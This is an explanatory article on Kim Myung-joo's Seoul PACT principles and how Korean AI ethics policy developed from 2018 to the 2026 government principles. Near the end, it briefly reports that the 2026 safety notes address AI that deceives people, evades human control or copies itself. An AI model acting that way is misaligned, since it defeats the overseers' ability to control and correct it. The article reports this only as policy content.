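# Kim Myung-joo and the Seoul PACT principles for AI ethics

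## How Korea came to write AI ethics guidelines, 2016 to 2018

Kim Myung-joo is a South Korean computer scientist and, since November 2024, the first director of the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI), a state-backed body that evaluates AI risks. He had worked on the ethics of computing for years before that, and his best-known work from that period is PACT, four principles for AI: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Publicness means roughly that the benefits of the technology should reach everybody. The South Korean government issued the principles in 2018, in ethics guidelines and an ethics charter for what it called the intelligent information society. Kim set them out again in a 2019 journal paper, under the name Seoul PACT.

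These were the first AI ethics principles that the Korean state officially issued. The government has since written others, and Kim now speaks about AI as a safety official. How much PACT influenced those later principles and what Kim says now depends partly on where its four principles came from and how much of them was Kim's own work.

### Kim's career before 2024

English-language sources spell Kim's given name in several ways: Myung-joo, Myuhng-joo, Myuhngjoo and Myung Joo. All are the same person, 김명주 in Korean.

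Kim earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. His official biography, Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, describes him as a security expert with more than thirty years in security and digital ethics. He was a professor in the Department of Information Security at Seoul Women's University when the science ministry appointed him to the institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024).

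Kim was already a familiar figure in Korean internet ethics when the government took up the subject of AI. The earliest ethics work in his biography is from 2012, when he helped to establish the Korea Society of Internet Ethics, and he later served as its president. From 2016 onwards he took on AI roles, including membership of an ethics committee for the intelligent information society, the chair of the AI Ethics Policy Forum, and a post in a division of the Digital Inclusion Forum at the National Information Society Agency, a public body that works on the government's digital policy. Since 2019 he has also led a research centre called RAISE, short for "Right AI with Security & Ethics".

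### The intelligent information society

From 2016 the Korean government used "intelligent information society" for a society run on AI, big data, connected devices and related technologies. The phrase is related to "fourth industrial revolution", which the World Economic Forum at Davos made popular that year. The sociologist Jang Jin-ho explained the connection to business readers in a government bulletin, 장 (2017), in *기업윤리 브리프스 2017-06*. In Jang's account, computers and the internet had brought the third industrial revolution and with it the information society. A longer list of technologies, from AI and robots to 3D printing and synthetic biology, was now bringing a society marked by machine intelligence, connections between almost everything, and the merging of once-separate fields.

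In December 2016 a group of ministries led by the science ministry published a master plan for the move to an "intelligent information society". The plan defined "intelligent information technology" as AI combined with data and networks that could do the higher kinds of information processing people do. It was mainly a plan for growth, but it listed an ethical and legal framework for these technologies as one of the government's main tasks. In 2017 the government set up a Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution to carry out the plan. The 2018 guidelines and charter came out of the task of creating the ethical and legal framework.

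A law was also a possibility. The state-backed Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) studied the legal side in *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (roughly, "A survey of law and institutions for the intelligent information society", 2017). The study reviewed preparations in the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, then Korea's own and their gaps. It started from the premise that AI would raise productivity and give people more leisure, but that people also expected it to eliminate jobs and threaten safety. SPRi concluded that Korea needed policy, and legislation to back it, to address these harms separately from its efforts to develop the technology. Policymakers at the time worried more that early regulation would stifle the industry, and they could issue an ethics document without that risk.

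### The incidents behind the concern

The reference list of Kim's paper, *Seoul PACT* (김, 2019), gives a fair idea of what people in the field had been reading. It includes admiring news reports on Watson, IBM's question-answering system, winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later detecting a rare leukaemia, and one on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, retiring in 2017 after it beat the world's top player 3–0. The decisive match for Koreans had come a year earlier, in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go is popular in Korea and few had expected a machine to win, so the result shocked the public, though it left more fascination than fear.

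The other reports are about failures. In 2015 Google apologised after its Photos app labelled black people as gorillas. In 2016 Microsoft had to delete racist messages that its chatbot Tay had posted on Twitter. The same year a Tesla driver died in the first fatal crash with the car's Autopilot switched on. All three cases happened abroad and involved foreign companies' products, so Korea was preparing for problems it knew mostly from reading about them.

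The crash raised the question of who is responsible for harm when a machine was in control, and Korean writers kept returning to it. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, a government body, devoted the January 2019 issue of its business-ethics monthly to AI. The issue opens with a column by the technology executive Han Sang-ki, 한 (2019), *인공지능 윤리의 주요 이슈와 기업의 대응* ("Main issues in AI ethics and how companies respond"), and then discusses a later Tesla death, in March 2018. Tesla held the driver responsible because the driver's hands had been off the wheel for the last six seconds. It did not explain why the system had failed to detect the concrete divider it hit. The family's lawyer argued that the car had misread the lane markings. The issue treats the dispute as a sign that the old rule, that whoever is driving is at fault, no longer settled who was responsible.

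### Kim's case for AI ethics in 2017

Kim had made a general argument for AI ethics in late 2017 in "인공지능 윤리의 필요성과 국내외 동향" ("The need for AI ethics, and trends at home and abroad"), an article for a magazine of Korea's communications society. The commission's bulletin reviewed the article at length and took from it five reasons for AI ethics.

The first is the nature of AI itself. Kim described it as highly autonomous software with superior intelligence, which might come to match human knowledge or exceed what people can predict and control. If society is then to treat such a system as an artificial moral agent rather than a mere product, it has to settle questions of ethical and legal responsibility beforehand. Otherwise the change will come while people are still confused about their values. This argument depends only on the possibility that people may begin to treat AI as a moral agent,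 not on whether it is one.

The second reason is the record of incidents. Besides self-driving cars and the Google Photos case, the review mentions disputes over who should bear the losses when robo-advisers (programs that manage investments) invest badly.

For the third argument, Kim looked for future problems in films and television, because AI was not yet in wide use. In *Her*, a man falls in love with an operating system that turns out to be talking with thousands of other customers at the same time. The film shows people responding to software as if it were a person, and Kim thought society should work out in advance how to live with that. Kim also used *Ex Machina* and *Westworld* as examples. The review defends the method by pointing out how often films have come true. As a forecast, this is the weakest of the five arguments, because people remember the films that came true and forget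 the rest. The method has held up better as a way of finding questions, at least with *Her*, which raised a good one.

The fourth reason most clearly reflects Kim's background in internet ethics. He saw AI ethics as a deeper and wider version of internet ethics, just as the fourth industrial revolution was of the third. He expected AI to worsen old internet problems such as leaks of personal data and unequal access to services. Internet ethics had mostly been a remedy for the side effects of going digital, and he thought AI ethics should be in place before the damage occurred.

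The last reason is competition. Countries and large companies were already working towards global standards for AI ethics, and whoever was unprepared would have to follow rules that others had written. A government intent on growth could accept this argument without giving anything up, and it may have contributed more to the guidelines than the other four reasons. It also explains why a small group of Korean specialists would try to write their own principles when several foreign sets were available. Kim cites many of these in the 2019 paper, including the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and scholars from other fields agreed on in California in January 2017.

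### The guidelines and the charter of 2018

The Information Culture Forum, an advisory body to the science ministry, had a subcommittee on the ethics of the intelligent information society. According to the commission's bulletin, this subcommittee wrote the draft guidelines, which became the basis for a draft ethics charter released in May 2018. The ministry, the forum and the National Information Society Agency jointly issued the guidelines and the charter that year. By October, *Safety Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Policy Responses* (Yang, 2018) had listed the guidelines among the government's measures on AI safety and described them as made in cooperation with the private sector.

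The guidelines set out separate duties for AI developers, suppliers and users under each of the four principles. The charter was a public declaration based on the guidelines.

Neither document had legal force. Yang still saw a need for legal reform on privacy and liability, and for more research on making AI transparent. Other critics found the documents too general. *‘인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인’의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*, a Korean overview of the field from the Center for Research Ethics Information, reports an October 2018 study by the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state think tank. The institute wrote that the guidelines, the charter and an older charter for robots had all stayed at the level of general norms. It called for work on particular uses and examined four itself: self-driving cars, medical AI, robo-advisers and autonomous weapons. The criticism is fair, although a text meant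 for every developer, supplier and user in the country could hardly have covered each use in detail.

In *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, Hwang and Park (2020) compared seven Korean AI ethics charters, including the 2018 guidelines, with seven threats they had drawn from news reports and research. They found that Korea had not yet responded properly to the loss of jobs to AI, one of the two fears that the 2017 legal study had started from.

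Hwang and Park's list also shows how suddenly these documents began to appear. Six of the seven date from 2018 and 2019, and the other is a draft charter for robots from 2007, which the government never adopted. PACT was the first of the official texts to appear, but the science ministry was one of several official bodies working on them at the same time. The Korea Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, had commissioned a study of ethical principles from the internet ethics society in 2017 and published its own principles in 2019. The same society studied the use of AI in government services for the interior ministry in 2018.

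### Kakao's charter

Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, moved faster than any ministry. On 31 January 2018 it published an ethics charter for its algorithms, the first in Korean industry according to the Center for Research Ethics Information. In five short articles, Kakao promises to keep its algorithms within the ethics of society and to guard against intentional discrimination in their results. It also promises to collect and use training data ethically, to let nobody tamper with an algorithm for their own ends, and to explain its algorithms to users as far as this does not harm its competitiveness.

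The two texts share some concerns. According to the commission's bulletin, the worries behind Kakao's charter included loss of control and lack of transparency, and PACT has principles on both. But Kakao's charter binds the company and was written for its developers, while the government's guidelines addressed a whole society and gave duties even to ordinary users. In the 2019 paper, Kim lists Kakao's charter among the references and objects that most existing AI ethics deals only with developers.

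Kakao's declaration came about four months before the draft charter, so Seoul PACT was the first from the government but not the first in Korea. In Kim's biography, Korea AISI calls it "Korea's first AI ethics declaration".

### Who wrote PACT

Accounts of the 2018 documents name institutions rather than individuals. Hwang and Park credit the guidelines to the ministry and the agency, and the commission's bulletin names the subcommittee but not its members. Kim's part has to be inferred from three other facts.

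The commission's bulletin prints a table of the draft guidelines, with the four principles and each group's duties, and the only reference under it is Kim's 2017 article. Kim therefore very probably had PACT in print some months before the government issued it. This is equally consistent with Kim having devised the principles and with Kim, as a committee member, reporting on work the committee had under way.

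The biography says that Kim sat on an ethics committee for the intelligent information society. The drafting subcommittee had almost exactly that name, so they are most likely the same body. Korea AISI describes his role there only as raising public understanding of AI ethics by "introducing" Seoul PACT, which could describe either the chief author or the person who gave the talks.

The third is the 2019 paper, written by Kim alone. In the abstract, Kim writes "We suggest a new artificial intelligence ethics, Seoul PACT", which reads like a description of Kim's own proposal. But the reference list includes the agency's web page for the official 2018 guidelines, and the commission's bulletin had already used the name "Seoul PACT" for the May 2018 draft charter.

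Kim was close to the drafting and became the principles' main public advocate. The sources describe his role only in general terms, and it is not known whether he, a colleague or the whole subcommittee chose the four principles.

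## What Seoul PACT says and how it works

In the abstract of the 2019 paper, Kim criticises the AI ethics codes that governments and public bodies had proposed by then. Most of them focused on developers, which Kim considered too narrow for a whole intelligent information society. They also started from so many principles that a particular organisation could not easily derive rules for its own situation. Kim's alternative has four principles and gives guidelines to developers, suppliers and users.

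In a 2020 master's thesis on teaching AI ethics in schools, *프로젝트기반 인공지능 윤리교육 프로그램 개발* ("Developing a project-based AI ethics education programme"), Bae Jin-a surveyed the AI and robot ethics codes of the time. A European network of robotics researchers wrote thirteen principles for robot developers in 2007, Japan wrote nine for AI developers, and the Asilomar list has 23. Bae found that foreign codes dealt mainly with the responsibilities of developers and suppliers, whereas the Korean guidelines of 2018 also covered those of users.

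Kim's second complaint is weaker than the first because some of the codes in the paper's reference list are short. The OECD agreed on five principles in May 2019, and Kakao's charter is just as short.

### The four principles

The definitions exist in two versions. The commission's bulletin prints those from the draft guidelines, and Bae's thesis reproduces those from the official 2018 text. Bae writes that the National Information Society Agency led the work and dates the draft to 2017, the year Kim published the article on the need for AI ethics.

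**Publicness** in the official text means that intelligent information technology should help as many people as possible, and that all humanity should share in the prosperity it creates. Its three keywords are fairness, no discrimination, and access. Two of the Asilomar principles, on shared benefit and shared prosperity, make the same points in nearly the same words. Whoever drafted this definition very probably worked from the Asilomar list, which Kim cites.

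**Accountability** means clearly dividing responsibility for accidents and carrying out social duties, such as sharing safety information and protecting users' interests. The draft referred more vaguely to all members of society being accountable as society changes.

**Controllability** means that people can control the technology, that they have prepared for malfunctions, and that users keep as much choice as possible about using it. The draft required only that people manage AI safely and control it appropriately.

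**Transparency** changed most between the two versions. The draft justified it on the grounds that outsiders cannot easily judge an AI's intelligence. Under the official definition, organisations should try to take account of the views of users, consumers and citizens when they design a product. They should also disclose the risks they expect and handle personal data properly at every stage. Most of this concerns how an organisation behaves. The original concern that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its results remains only as the keyword "explainability".

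### Three roles and 38 guidelines

Kim calls developers, suppliers and users the "primitive members" of the intelligent information society, using "primitive" in the computing sense of a basic element for building more complicated things. Kim wrote 38 "canonical guidelines" based on the four principles for these three roles.

Four principles and three roles make a grid of twelve cells. If each guideline belongs to one cell, the average is just over three, and some cells must hold more than others. The commission's bulletin prints a condensed grid from the draft guidelines:

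| | Developer | Supplier | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicness** | Keep social discrimination out of the technology; make it accessible to vulnerable people | Supply products that serve the public interest; place orders with good intent | Help to improve products for the public good; follow the rules of conduct for consumers |
| **Accountability** | Share responsibility for the whole process from development to use, and for its results; keep exchanging information and updating the technology | Share responsibility for social harm from the product's spread and use; set rules for compensation after accidents | Know the ethical responsibility that comes with using a product; follow the instructions |
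| **Controllability** | Review exceptional situations; build in technical controls | Identify risks in distribution; arrange safety checks and control measures | Learn the instructions for the products and services used |
| **Transparency** | Share necessary data in an emergency and help to find a solution; develop no technology for concealment | Share information about risks with users; provide training and manuals | Know the right to demand an explanation from the developer or supplier; share information about faults and side effects |

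Some of these duties correspond to cases in the same issue of the bulletin. Amazon had scrapped a recruiting program that marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's" or showed they had attended a women's college. Under PACT, this is a failure of publicness by the developer. In the opening column, Han Sang-ki also mentions that buyers of the humanoid robot Pepper have to sign a consent form listing things they must not do with it. The form is a contract, so it binds buyers, unlike PACT's user guidelines.

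The condensed grid contains about two dozen separate duties, far fewer than 38, but it is a summary and may leave some out. Neither the commission nor Bae says how many guidelines the official 2018 text contains. In the abstract, Kim presents the 38 as part of a new proposal, so it is unclear whether they repeat the government's guidelines or revise them. The definitions changed between the draft and the official text, so the guidelines under them may have changed too.

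### Deriving guidelines for one organisation

An organisation can hold more than one of the three roles, so Kim's method is to identify which roles it holds, collect the guidelines for each, and merge them into a single list. In its simplest form, the merger is a union of sets, so an organisation that is both supplier and user follows S ∪ U, where S is the set of supplier guidelines and U the set of user guidelines. Three roles allow seven combinations, so the 38 guidelines can produce seven different lists before anyone adapts the wording.

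In a hypothetical case, a ministry buys a chatbot from a software company and offers it to citizens who have questions about benefits. The company is the developer, the citizens are users, and the ministry is a supplier because it provides the service. The draft's wording supports calling the ministry a supplier, because the supplier's duty of "good intent" applies to placing orders, as the ministry does when it commissions software. If its own staff rely on the chatbot's answers, the ministry is also a user.

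As a supplier, the ministry has to test the chatbot for safety and make sure it serves the public interest. It also has to decide how to compensate people who lose money through a wrong answer, and warn citizens about known risks. As a user, it has to learn and follow the company's instructions and report any faults. It may also demand an explanation of how the chatbot works.

Some of these duties combine easily. The ministry can ask the company to explain the chatbot and how to use it, then draw on the answers to warn citizens about the risks and write a guide for the public.

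The list changes if the ministry's role changes. If its technicians later retrain the chatbot on the ministry's own records, the ministry also becomes a developer and has to keep discrimination out of the system, make it accessible to vulnerable people and build in technical controls. The method's main practical advantage is that the ministry does not need a new code for this, because the guidelines for developers already exist.

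### The e-government application

Kim applied the method to the South Korean government. The application has its own section in the twelve-page paper and comes first in the Korean title, which describes ethics guidelines for "intelligent e-government services" using Seoul PACT. The paper's references include the interior ministry's 2017 plan for intelligent government and a consultancy report on redesigning public-sector work with AI.

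In the abstract, Kim calls the government a "special member" and derives a "full set" of guidelines for it, probably because the government holds all three roles. It develops AI systems or has them built, supplies services to citizens, and uses AI in its own offices. If so, all 38 guidelines apply to it.

Kim may have drawn here on the internet ethics society's 2018 study of AI in government services, which the Center for Research Ethics Information mentions, but the shared subject alone does not show that the paper came out of that study.

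The government was a sensible choice for a first application because it probably has the widest range of roles of any Korean organisation and had already decided to bring AI into its services. But it is also the easiest case for the method, since an organisation with every role needs every guideline. A hospital or a bank would have better tested how the method selects guidelines.

### Whether four principles are enough

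Kim favours a minimal list for flexibility, reasoning that an organisation can derive its own guidelines more easily from a few principles than from many. A short list also makes the grid smaller, with twelve cells instead of the 69 that would result from spreading the 23 Asilomar principles over three roles.

The flexibility, however, comes mostly from the roles. One could sort the 23 Asilomar principles by role and merge them in the same way. An organisation doesn't necessarily have less to read, either. The Korean government would have 38 guidelines to follow, more than the whole Asilomar list. But four principles do give people a structure they can remember, which matters in a document meant for the whole public.

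Because the list is short, several familiar concerns appear under other names. Fairness, for example, falls under publicness, together with access and the ban on discrimination.

Three of the principles deal with safety. Accountability covers sharing safety information, controllability includes handling malfunctions and managing risk, and transparency includes disclosing expected risks. An organisation that assigned each principle to a different department would have three departments working on safety, and would have to decide for itself which one was in charge.

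Privacy gets the weakest treatment. The condensed grid omits it, although Kim had expected AI to worsen leaks of personal data, among other problems. The official text adds a clause on personal data to the definition of transparency but leaves privacy out of the keywords. Transparency is an odd place for the clause, since protecting privacy often means withholding information.

A case in the commission's bulletin shows the gap. Some Chinese companies had put wireless sensors in workers' helmets and caps, and used AI to detect their emotions from their brainwaves. The companies said this helped them adjust workloads and prevent violence. In PACT's terms, an employer that buys such a system is a user, while the workers may hold none of the three roles. The draft requires the employer to learn and follow the instructions and report side effects, and it could do all this while reading its workers'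 emotions every day. The official clause on personal data would help, at least in principle. But the draft essentially treats the user as a consumer, and a consumer's duties are too light for an organisation that uses AI on other people.

Later Korean principles list these concerns separately. The Korea Communications Commission's November 2019 list includes safety, non-discrimination and privacy. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) lists the government's seven 2026 ethics principles, which include privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, and safety.

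Another limit is that the method sorts organisations by role and ignores what their AI is for. A ministry with a benefits chatbot and a police force with a face-recognition system may both be suppliers and users, in which case they would start from the same guidelines, even though a mistake by the police system could put an innocent person in custody. The Korea Information Society Development Institute had called for work on particular uses. The e-government application only partly provides this, because government includes both the chatbot and the face-recognition system.

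### Conflicts between duties

Merged duties can conflict. Suppose the ministry retrains its chatbot, which then gives hundreds of people wrong advice. As a developer, the ministry has to share the data that others need to solve the problem. That data may include citizens' benefit claims, which the ministry also has to handle properly as personal data. Both duties come under transparency, so ranking the four principles would not resolve the conflict. The ministry could remove the names first, but this takes time in an emergency, and people may still be identifiable from the details of their claims.

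Kim mentions no order of priority among the principles in the paper's abstract. Other codes of the time did set priorities, at least for a single technology. Germany's rules for self-driving cars, which Bae summarises, put human life first. If a crash is unavoidable, the car should damage property or harm animals rather than injure a person. Such a rule is much easier to write for cars than for every use of AI.

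A guideline can also be weakened when one organisation holds several roles. Users have the right to demand an explanation from the developer or supplier, which is useful when they are separate organisations. When a government department builds a system for its own staff, it is both user and developer, so the right depends on one office being willing to question another. Citizens who use a public-facing system directly can still demand an explanation.

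### Checking compliance

Several of the duties are hard to check. An auditor can check whether a supplier provided a manual, but can hardly measure whether it placed an order "with good intent". In the paper's abstract, Kim describes the principles, the guidelines, the method of derivation and one application, but mentions no test of compliance or body to carry one out.

Han's column has more practical advice on this point, though only for companies. Han told them to have an ethics committee review products before launch, check training data for bias, enforce their ethical rules through an internal process, and give users a way to report problems. PACT covers in more detail who owes what to whom, but an organisation that adopted it would still have needed such arrangements.

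Other researchers later worked on ways to measure AI ethics. Bae, who agreed with PACT's approach of addressing each group separately, wrote checklists for pupils to use before and after their AI projects. In *A Study on the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Measurement indicators*, So and Ahn (2022) used a literature review, expert interviews and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, to derive 43 indicators for protecting personal rights and property. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the science ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute produced self-checklists in 2023. These were for newer standards, which the government had already adopted in place of PACT.

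## What Korean policy kept and what it replaced, 2019 to 2026

PACT was the Korean state's first official set of AI ethics principles, but it attracted little attention. In 2018 AI was still one of several "intelligent information technologies", and the government's interest in it was mainly industrial. The slogan of its policy for the fourth industrial revolution was "D·N·A", for data, networks and AI. Its reports of May 2018 and January 2019 dealt far more with developing AI than with AI ethics. The Korean public knew AI mostly through AlphaGo, and no Korean AI product had yet caused a scandal.

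### The regulator's principles of 2019

The Korea Communications Commission, together with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, published its principles for a "user-centred intelligent information society" on 11 November 2019. The seven principles, which have no legal force, are human-centred services, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety, non-discrimination, participation, and privacy and data governance.

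The regulator kept the PACT names for accountability and transparency. Its non-discrimination principle covers part of publicness. Controllability is missing, and the nearest equivalent is under safety, where providers and users are each supposed to prepare for harm. The regulator went further than PACT on transparency. PACT's official definition mentioned explainability only as a keyword, while the regulator said that if a service has damaged a user's basic rights, the company should be able to explain the main factors behind its prediction, recommendation or decision. But the regulator limited the general duty of disclosure to what would not harm a company's legitimate interests, much as Kakao had done in its charter.

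Users share responsibility with companies and government, as they do in PACT. But the regulator was thinking of broadcasting and telecoms, so its "user" is essentially a customer.

The internet ethics society that Kim helped to found carried out the regulator's 2017 study of ethical principles, but it is not known whether anything from PACT reached the 2019 text that way. The OECD principles of May 2019 are at least as likely a source. They cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability, which together match most of the regulator's list. The law firm Shin & Kim told its clients that the OECD and EU texts were the international background, and expected the seven principles to shape later regulation.

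### PACT in a statute

The best evidence that PACT influenced policy is the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization of 9 June 2020. The official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) gives Article 62 the title "Ethics for Intelligent Information Society", and the article's first paragraph specifies the content of the PACT principles. Two months earlier, the ministry had begun work on the standards that would replace PACT.

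Article 62 seems to have had little practical effect. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, reviewed the rules on AI in public bodies for two digital-rights groups. They discuss this Act's provisions on access for disabled and elderly people, information security and safety measures, but not Article 62. Article 60 allows the science minister to set minimum safety measures, including ways to shut a system down from outside in an emergency. Such measures would have given controllability some practical content, but as far as Chang and colleagues could tell, the ministry had not issued any.

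Their report also covers AI in e-government services, the subject of Kim's 2019 application. A 2021 amendment to the Electronic Government Act allowed agencies to use AI in these services. Under the interior ministry's guidelines, the heads of agencies should "strive" to guarantee people's rights to refuse a service, object and demand an explanation. PACT also gave users a right to an explanation and as much choice as possible. But data protection law contains similar rights, and the articles that the report quotes do not mention PACT. In April 2021, the interior ministry produced a more detailed draft guide for officials, which included an ethics review at the planning stage of each project. The ministry had not adopted it by the end of 2024.

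### The 2020 ethics standards

The government's December 2019 National Strategy for AI was its first programme to deal specifically with AI's effects on society, and one of its tasks was to write ethics standards. According to the science ministry's press release on the standards, a research group of AI ethics specialists began analysing Korean and foreign principles in April 2020. The ministry then consulted other experts for three months, released a draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. It presented the final version to the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution on 23 December.

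The standards make "humanity" the highest value. Under it, they set out three principles: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. Ten requirements put these into practice: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, prevention of harm, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Compliance is voluntary, and one stated aim was to avoid holding back research or burdening companies that earn a legitimate profit.

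The list includes three of the four PACT principles by name. Controllability is again missing, but most of it comes under safety, which says users should be able to control a system when it makes an obvious error or causes harm. Publicness has narrowed to using AI for the common interest and educating people about it, while discrimination and access now come mainly under diversity.

Publicness is still the most interesting of the three, because few codes outside Korea have a principle by that name. Accountability and transparency appear in nearly every code of the period, so their presence proves little. The research group studied Korean principles and almost certainly knew the ministry's own. But the Korean word is an ordinary one for serving the public, and the group could have chosen it without PACT. The press release cites the OECD and the EU as models and doesn't mention PACT. Shin &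 Kim likewise traced the November draft to the regulator's principles and the international texts. Even a clear match with the OECD principles would not show who influenced whom, because Korea chaired the expert group that drafted them.

The standards still name developers, suppliers and users, and the accountability requirement calls for a clear division of responsibility among them. But the standards don't give each group separate duties, so an organisation could no longer work out its own list of guidelines from its roles, as it could with Kim's method. The ministry promised checklists for each role later.

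The standards set no fixed order of priority for principles that conflict, and recommend that the people concerned discuss each case. An appendix says the standards do not assume that AI is conscious or treat it as a person. In 2017, Kim's first reason for having AI ethics was that society might treat AI as a moral agent.

No source lists Kim as a member of the research group. Kim's biography lists chair of the AI Ethics Policy Forum as a position, and the ministry ran a forum of that name after issuing the standards. Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* describes the forum's third meeting, in August 2022, where companies and officials compared their experiences. Kim therefore very probably had an official part in discussing how to apply the standards, though this is not evidence that Kim helped write them.

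### Lee Luda and the AI Basic Act

Iruda, or Lee Luda, was a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old female student. The start-up ScatterLab released it in the same month as the ethics standards, and it gained about 750,000 users in two weeks. It then made abusive remarks about gay people, disabled people and black people, and ScatterLab suspended it after about twenty days. ScatterLab had built it from the private messages of some 600,000 people, collected through its other apps without proper consent.

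The privacy regulator fined ScatterLab in April 2021 under existing data protection law. The National Human Rights Commission dismissed a complaint from the Institute for Digital Rights, a campaign group, because the chatbot Lee Luda was not human. Chang Yeo-kyung, the group's executive director, recalled the episode in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* ("The rights of the 'affected person'", 2026), an interview for a Korean health journal.

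The scandal turned AI ethics into a public issue and strengthened the case for legislation. After several years of competing bills, the National Assembly merged nineteen of them into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. It came into force on 22 January 2026. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list, the Act's chapter on ethics and trustworthiness begins with ethics principles in Article 27 and includes a duty of transparency in Article 31. Transparency, one of the PACT principles, became a separate legal duty, at least for the companies the Act covers, while ethics principles themselves remained voluntary.

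### The patient and the job applicant

Chang's main objection to the Act concerns who has duties under it. In the interview, Chang describes a typical supply chain in which a global company such as Microsoft develops a general-purpose AI, the Korean telecoms company KT adapts it for the local market, and a hospital buys the result. The Act classes the hospital as a user. The hospital then uses the AI to help decide whether a patient has an operation, or how soon the patient gets a bed. The patient is an "affected person", someone on whom others use AI.

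Chang says that under the ministry's detailed rules, legal responsibility ends with KT, and a patient whom the program misdiagnoses cannot require the hospital to explain. Chang describes a similar case in recruitment, where rejected applicants asked public bodies why they had failed. The bodies replied that another company had supplied the program and that it had given the applicants a B. Chang points out that EU law requires organisations that use such systems to explain their decisions and keep records.

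The Act defines affected persons and mentions them in its basic principles, which Chang counts as a success for campaigners, but it lacks specific protections for them. Chang wants affected people to know when someone is using AI on them, to receive an explanation, to object, to take part in impact assessments, and to be able to refuse. Chang admits that refusal is hard to arrange when a system works on large groups. Chang thinks the older legal idea of a victim is not enough, because victims have to prove what caused their injury, whereas an affected person can have rights before any harm occurs.

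PACT deals with the hospital better than the Act does. Under PACT, one organisation can have several roles. The hospital would probably be a supplier as well as a user, because it provides patients with a service that depends on AI. It would then have to arrange safety checks and decide how to compensate people after accidents.

PACT serves the patient less well. It gives the right to an explanation to users, and a patient whose doctor runs a scan through a program is not a user in any ordinary sense. Stretching "user" to include patients would also give them a user's duties, such as learning the instructions. Job applicants have the same problem. The publicness principle rules out discrimination against them, and the transparency principle includes listening to citizens, but neither specifies whom they can ask for an explanation. Chang's objection therefore applies to PACT, which has no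 role for affected people.

### The 2026 ethics principles

Article 27 gave the government a reason to write new principles, and the science ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute began work in December 2025. DigitalToday reports that an advisory committee of nine discussed the direction and a working group of eight wrote the draft. Neither that article nor DigitalToday's *Science ministry launches advisory panel to draft AI ethics principles* names the members, so it is unclear whether Kim was one of them. Both present the 2020 standards as the starting point.

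The draft of May 2026 had six principles: human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, and transparency. It left out accountability, one of PACT's four principles, so the drafters were probably not working from PACT. The ministry had restored accountability by 14 August, when it presented a revised draft at a seminar. It announced the final version on 24 August, after collecting 153 comments in all.

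The official text has three core values: human dignity, the common good of society, and the sustainability of humanity. Its seven principles are human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, and transparency. They apply to all of society and are meant to be the basis for sector-specific ethics rules, but are not legally binding. Like the 2020 standards, they have no order of priority.

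| | Regulator's principles, 2019 | 2020 ethics standards | 2026 ethics principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicness** | Partly under non-discrimination | A requirement | Mainly under the common good and fairness |
| **Accountability** | A principle | A requirement | A principle |
| **Controllability** | Partly under safety | Partly under safety | Part of human-centredness |
| **Transparency** | A principle | A requirement | A principle |
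| **Who has duties** | Government, companies and users | Everyone, without separate lists | Suppliers, users, and government and society, with separate lists |

The term "controllability" returns, but only as the label of one clause. Under that clause, people should define an AI system's job and be able to intervene when necessary. According to the explanatory notes, nobody can supervise every step of a complicated system, so suppliers should provide ways to check, limit or stop it. The notes on safety cover malfunctions as well as AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself.

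The seven principles resemble PACT most closely in their layout. They contain twenty clauses, and the notes assign separate duties under each one to suppliers, users, and government and society. Laid out as a table, these duties fill sixty cells, compared with twelve in PACT. "Supplier" now includes developers. Under the definitions, one person or organisation can also have several roles, as in PACT. The official text does not credit PACT or Kim for any of this, and a table of duties by role is a fairly obvious format.

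Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* treats users' responsibility as the notable new feature. PACT had already given users duties, mostly to follow instructions and report faults. Under the 2026 principles, users should check what an AI system produces, avoid depending on it too much, and tell others when they share work made with it. They should not bypass its safeguards, use it to spread false information or make sexual images of people without their consent, or blame it for their own decisions.

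Users now also have duties to the people they use AI on. They should not use it to track or monitor others unfairly, and if they process other people's data at work, they need a procedure for those people to exercise their rights. An employer that reads workers' emotions from their brainwaves would have trouble meeting these duties.

The 2026 principles partly meet Chang's objection. They define affected persons, and suppliers should explain important decisions to the people concerned and give them a way to object. Public bodies should not use procurement as a reason to pass their responsibility to others, as happened with Chang's job applicants. The hospital is still a difficult case. As a user, it should understand the basis of the program's results before relying on them, but the duty to explain them to patients falls on the supplier. The definition of a supplier includes organisations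 that operate AI systems, so the hospital may well count as one. But if it refused to explain, the patient could not enforce the principles.

### A common reference without legal force

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that the principles state what the government considers important and that there is no penalty for ignoring them. Choi thinks ethical problems differ so much between services that industries and companies need to write more concrete codes of their own. An industry official told the newspaper that companies have to do most of what the principles cover anyway. The 2018 guidelines also drew complaints within months that they were too general.

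The ministry argues that a common text would give a shared basis to the guidelines from different ministries and sectors, which had become so numerous that it was no longer clear how they related to each other. It also thinks agreement should come before law. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* reports that ministry official Choi Woo-seok argued at the August seminar that if people followed the principles properly, more regulation would be unnecessary.

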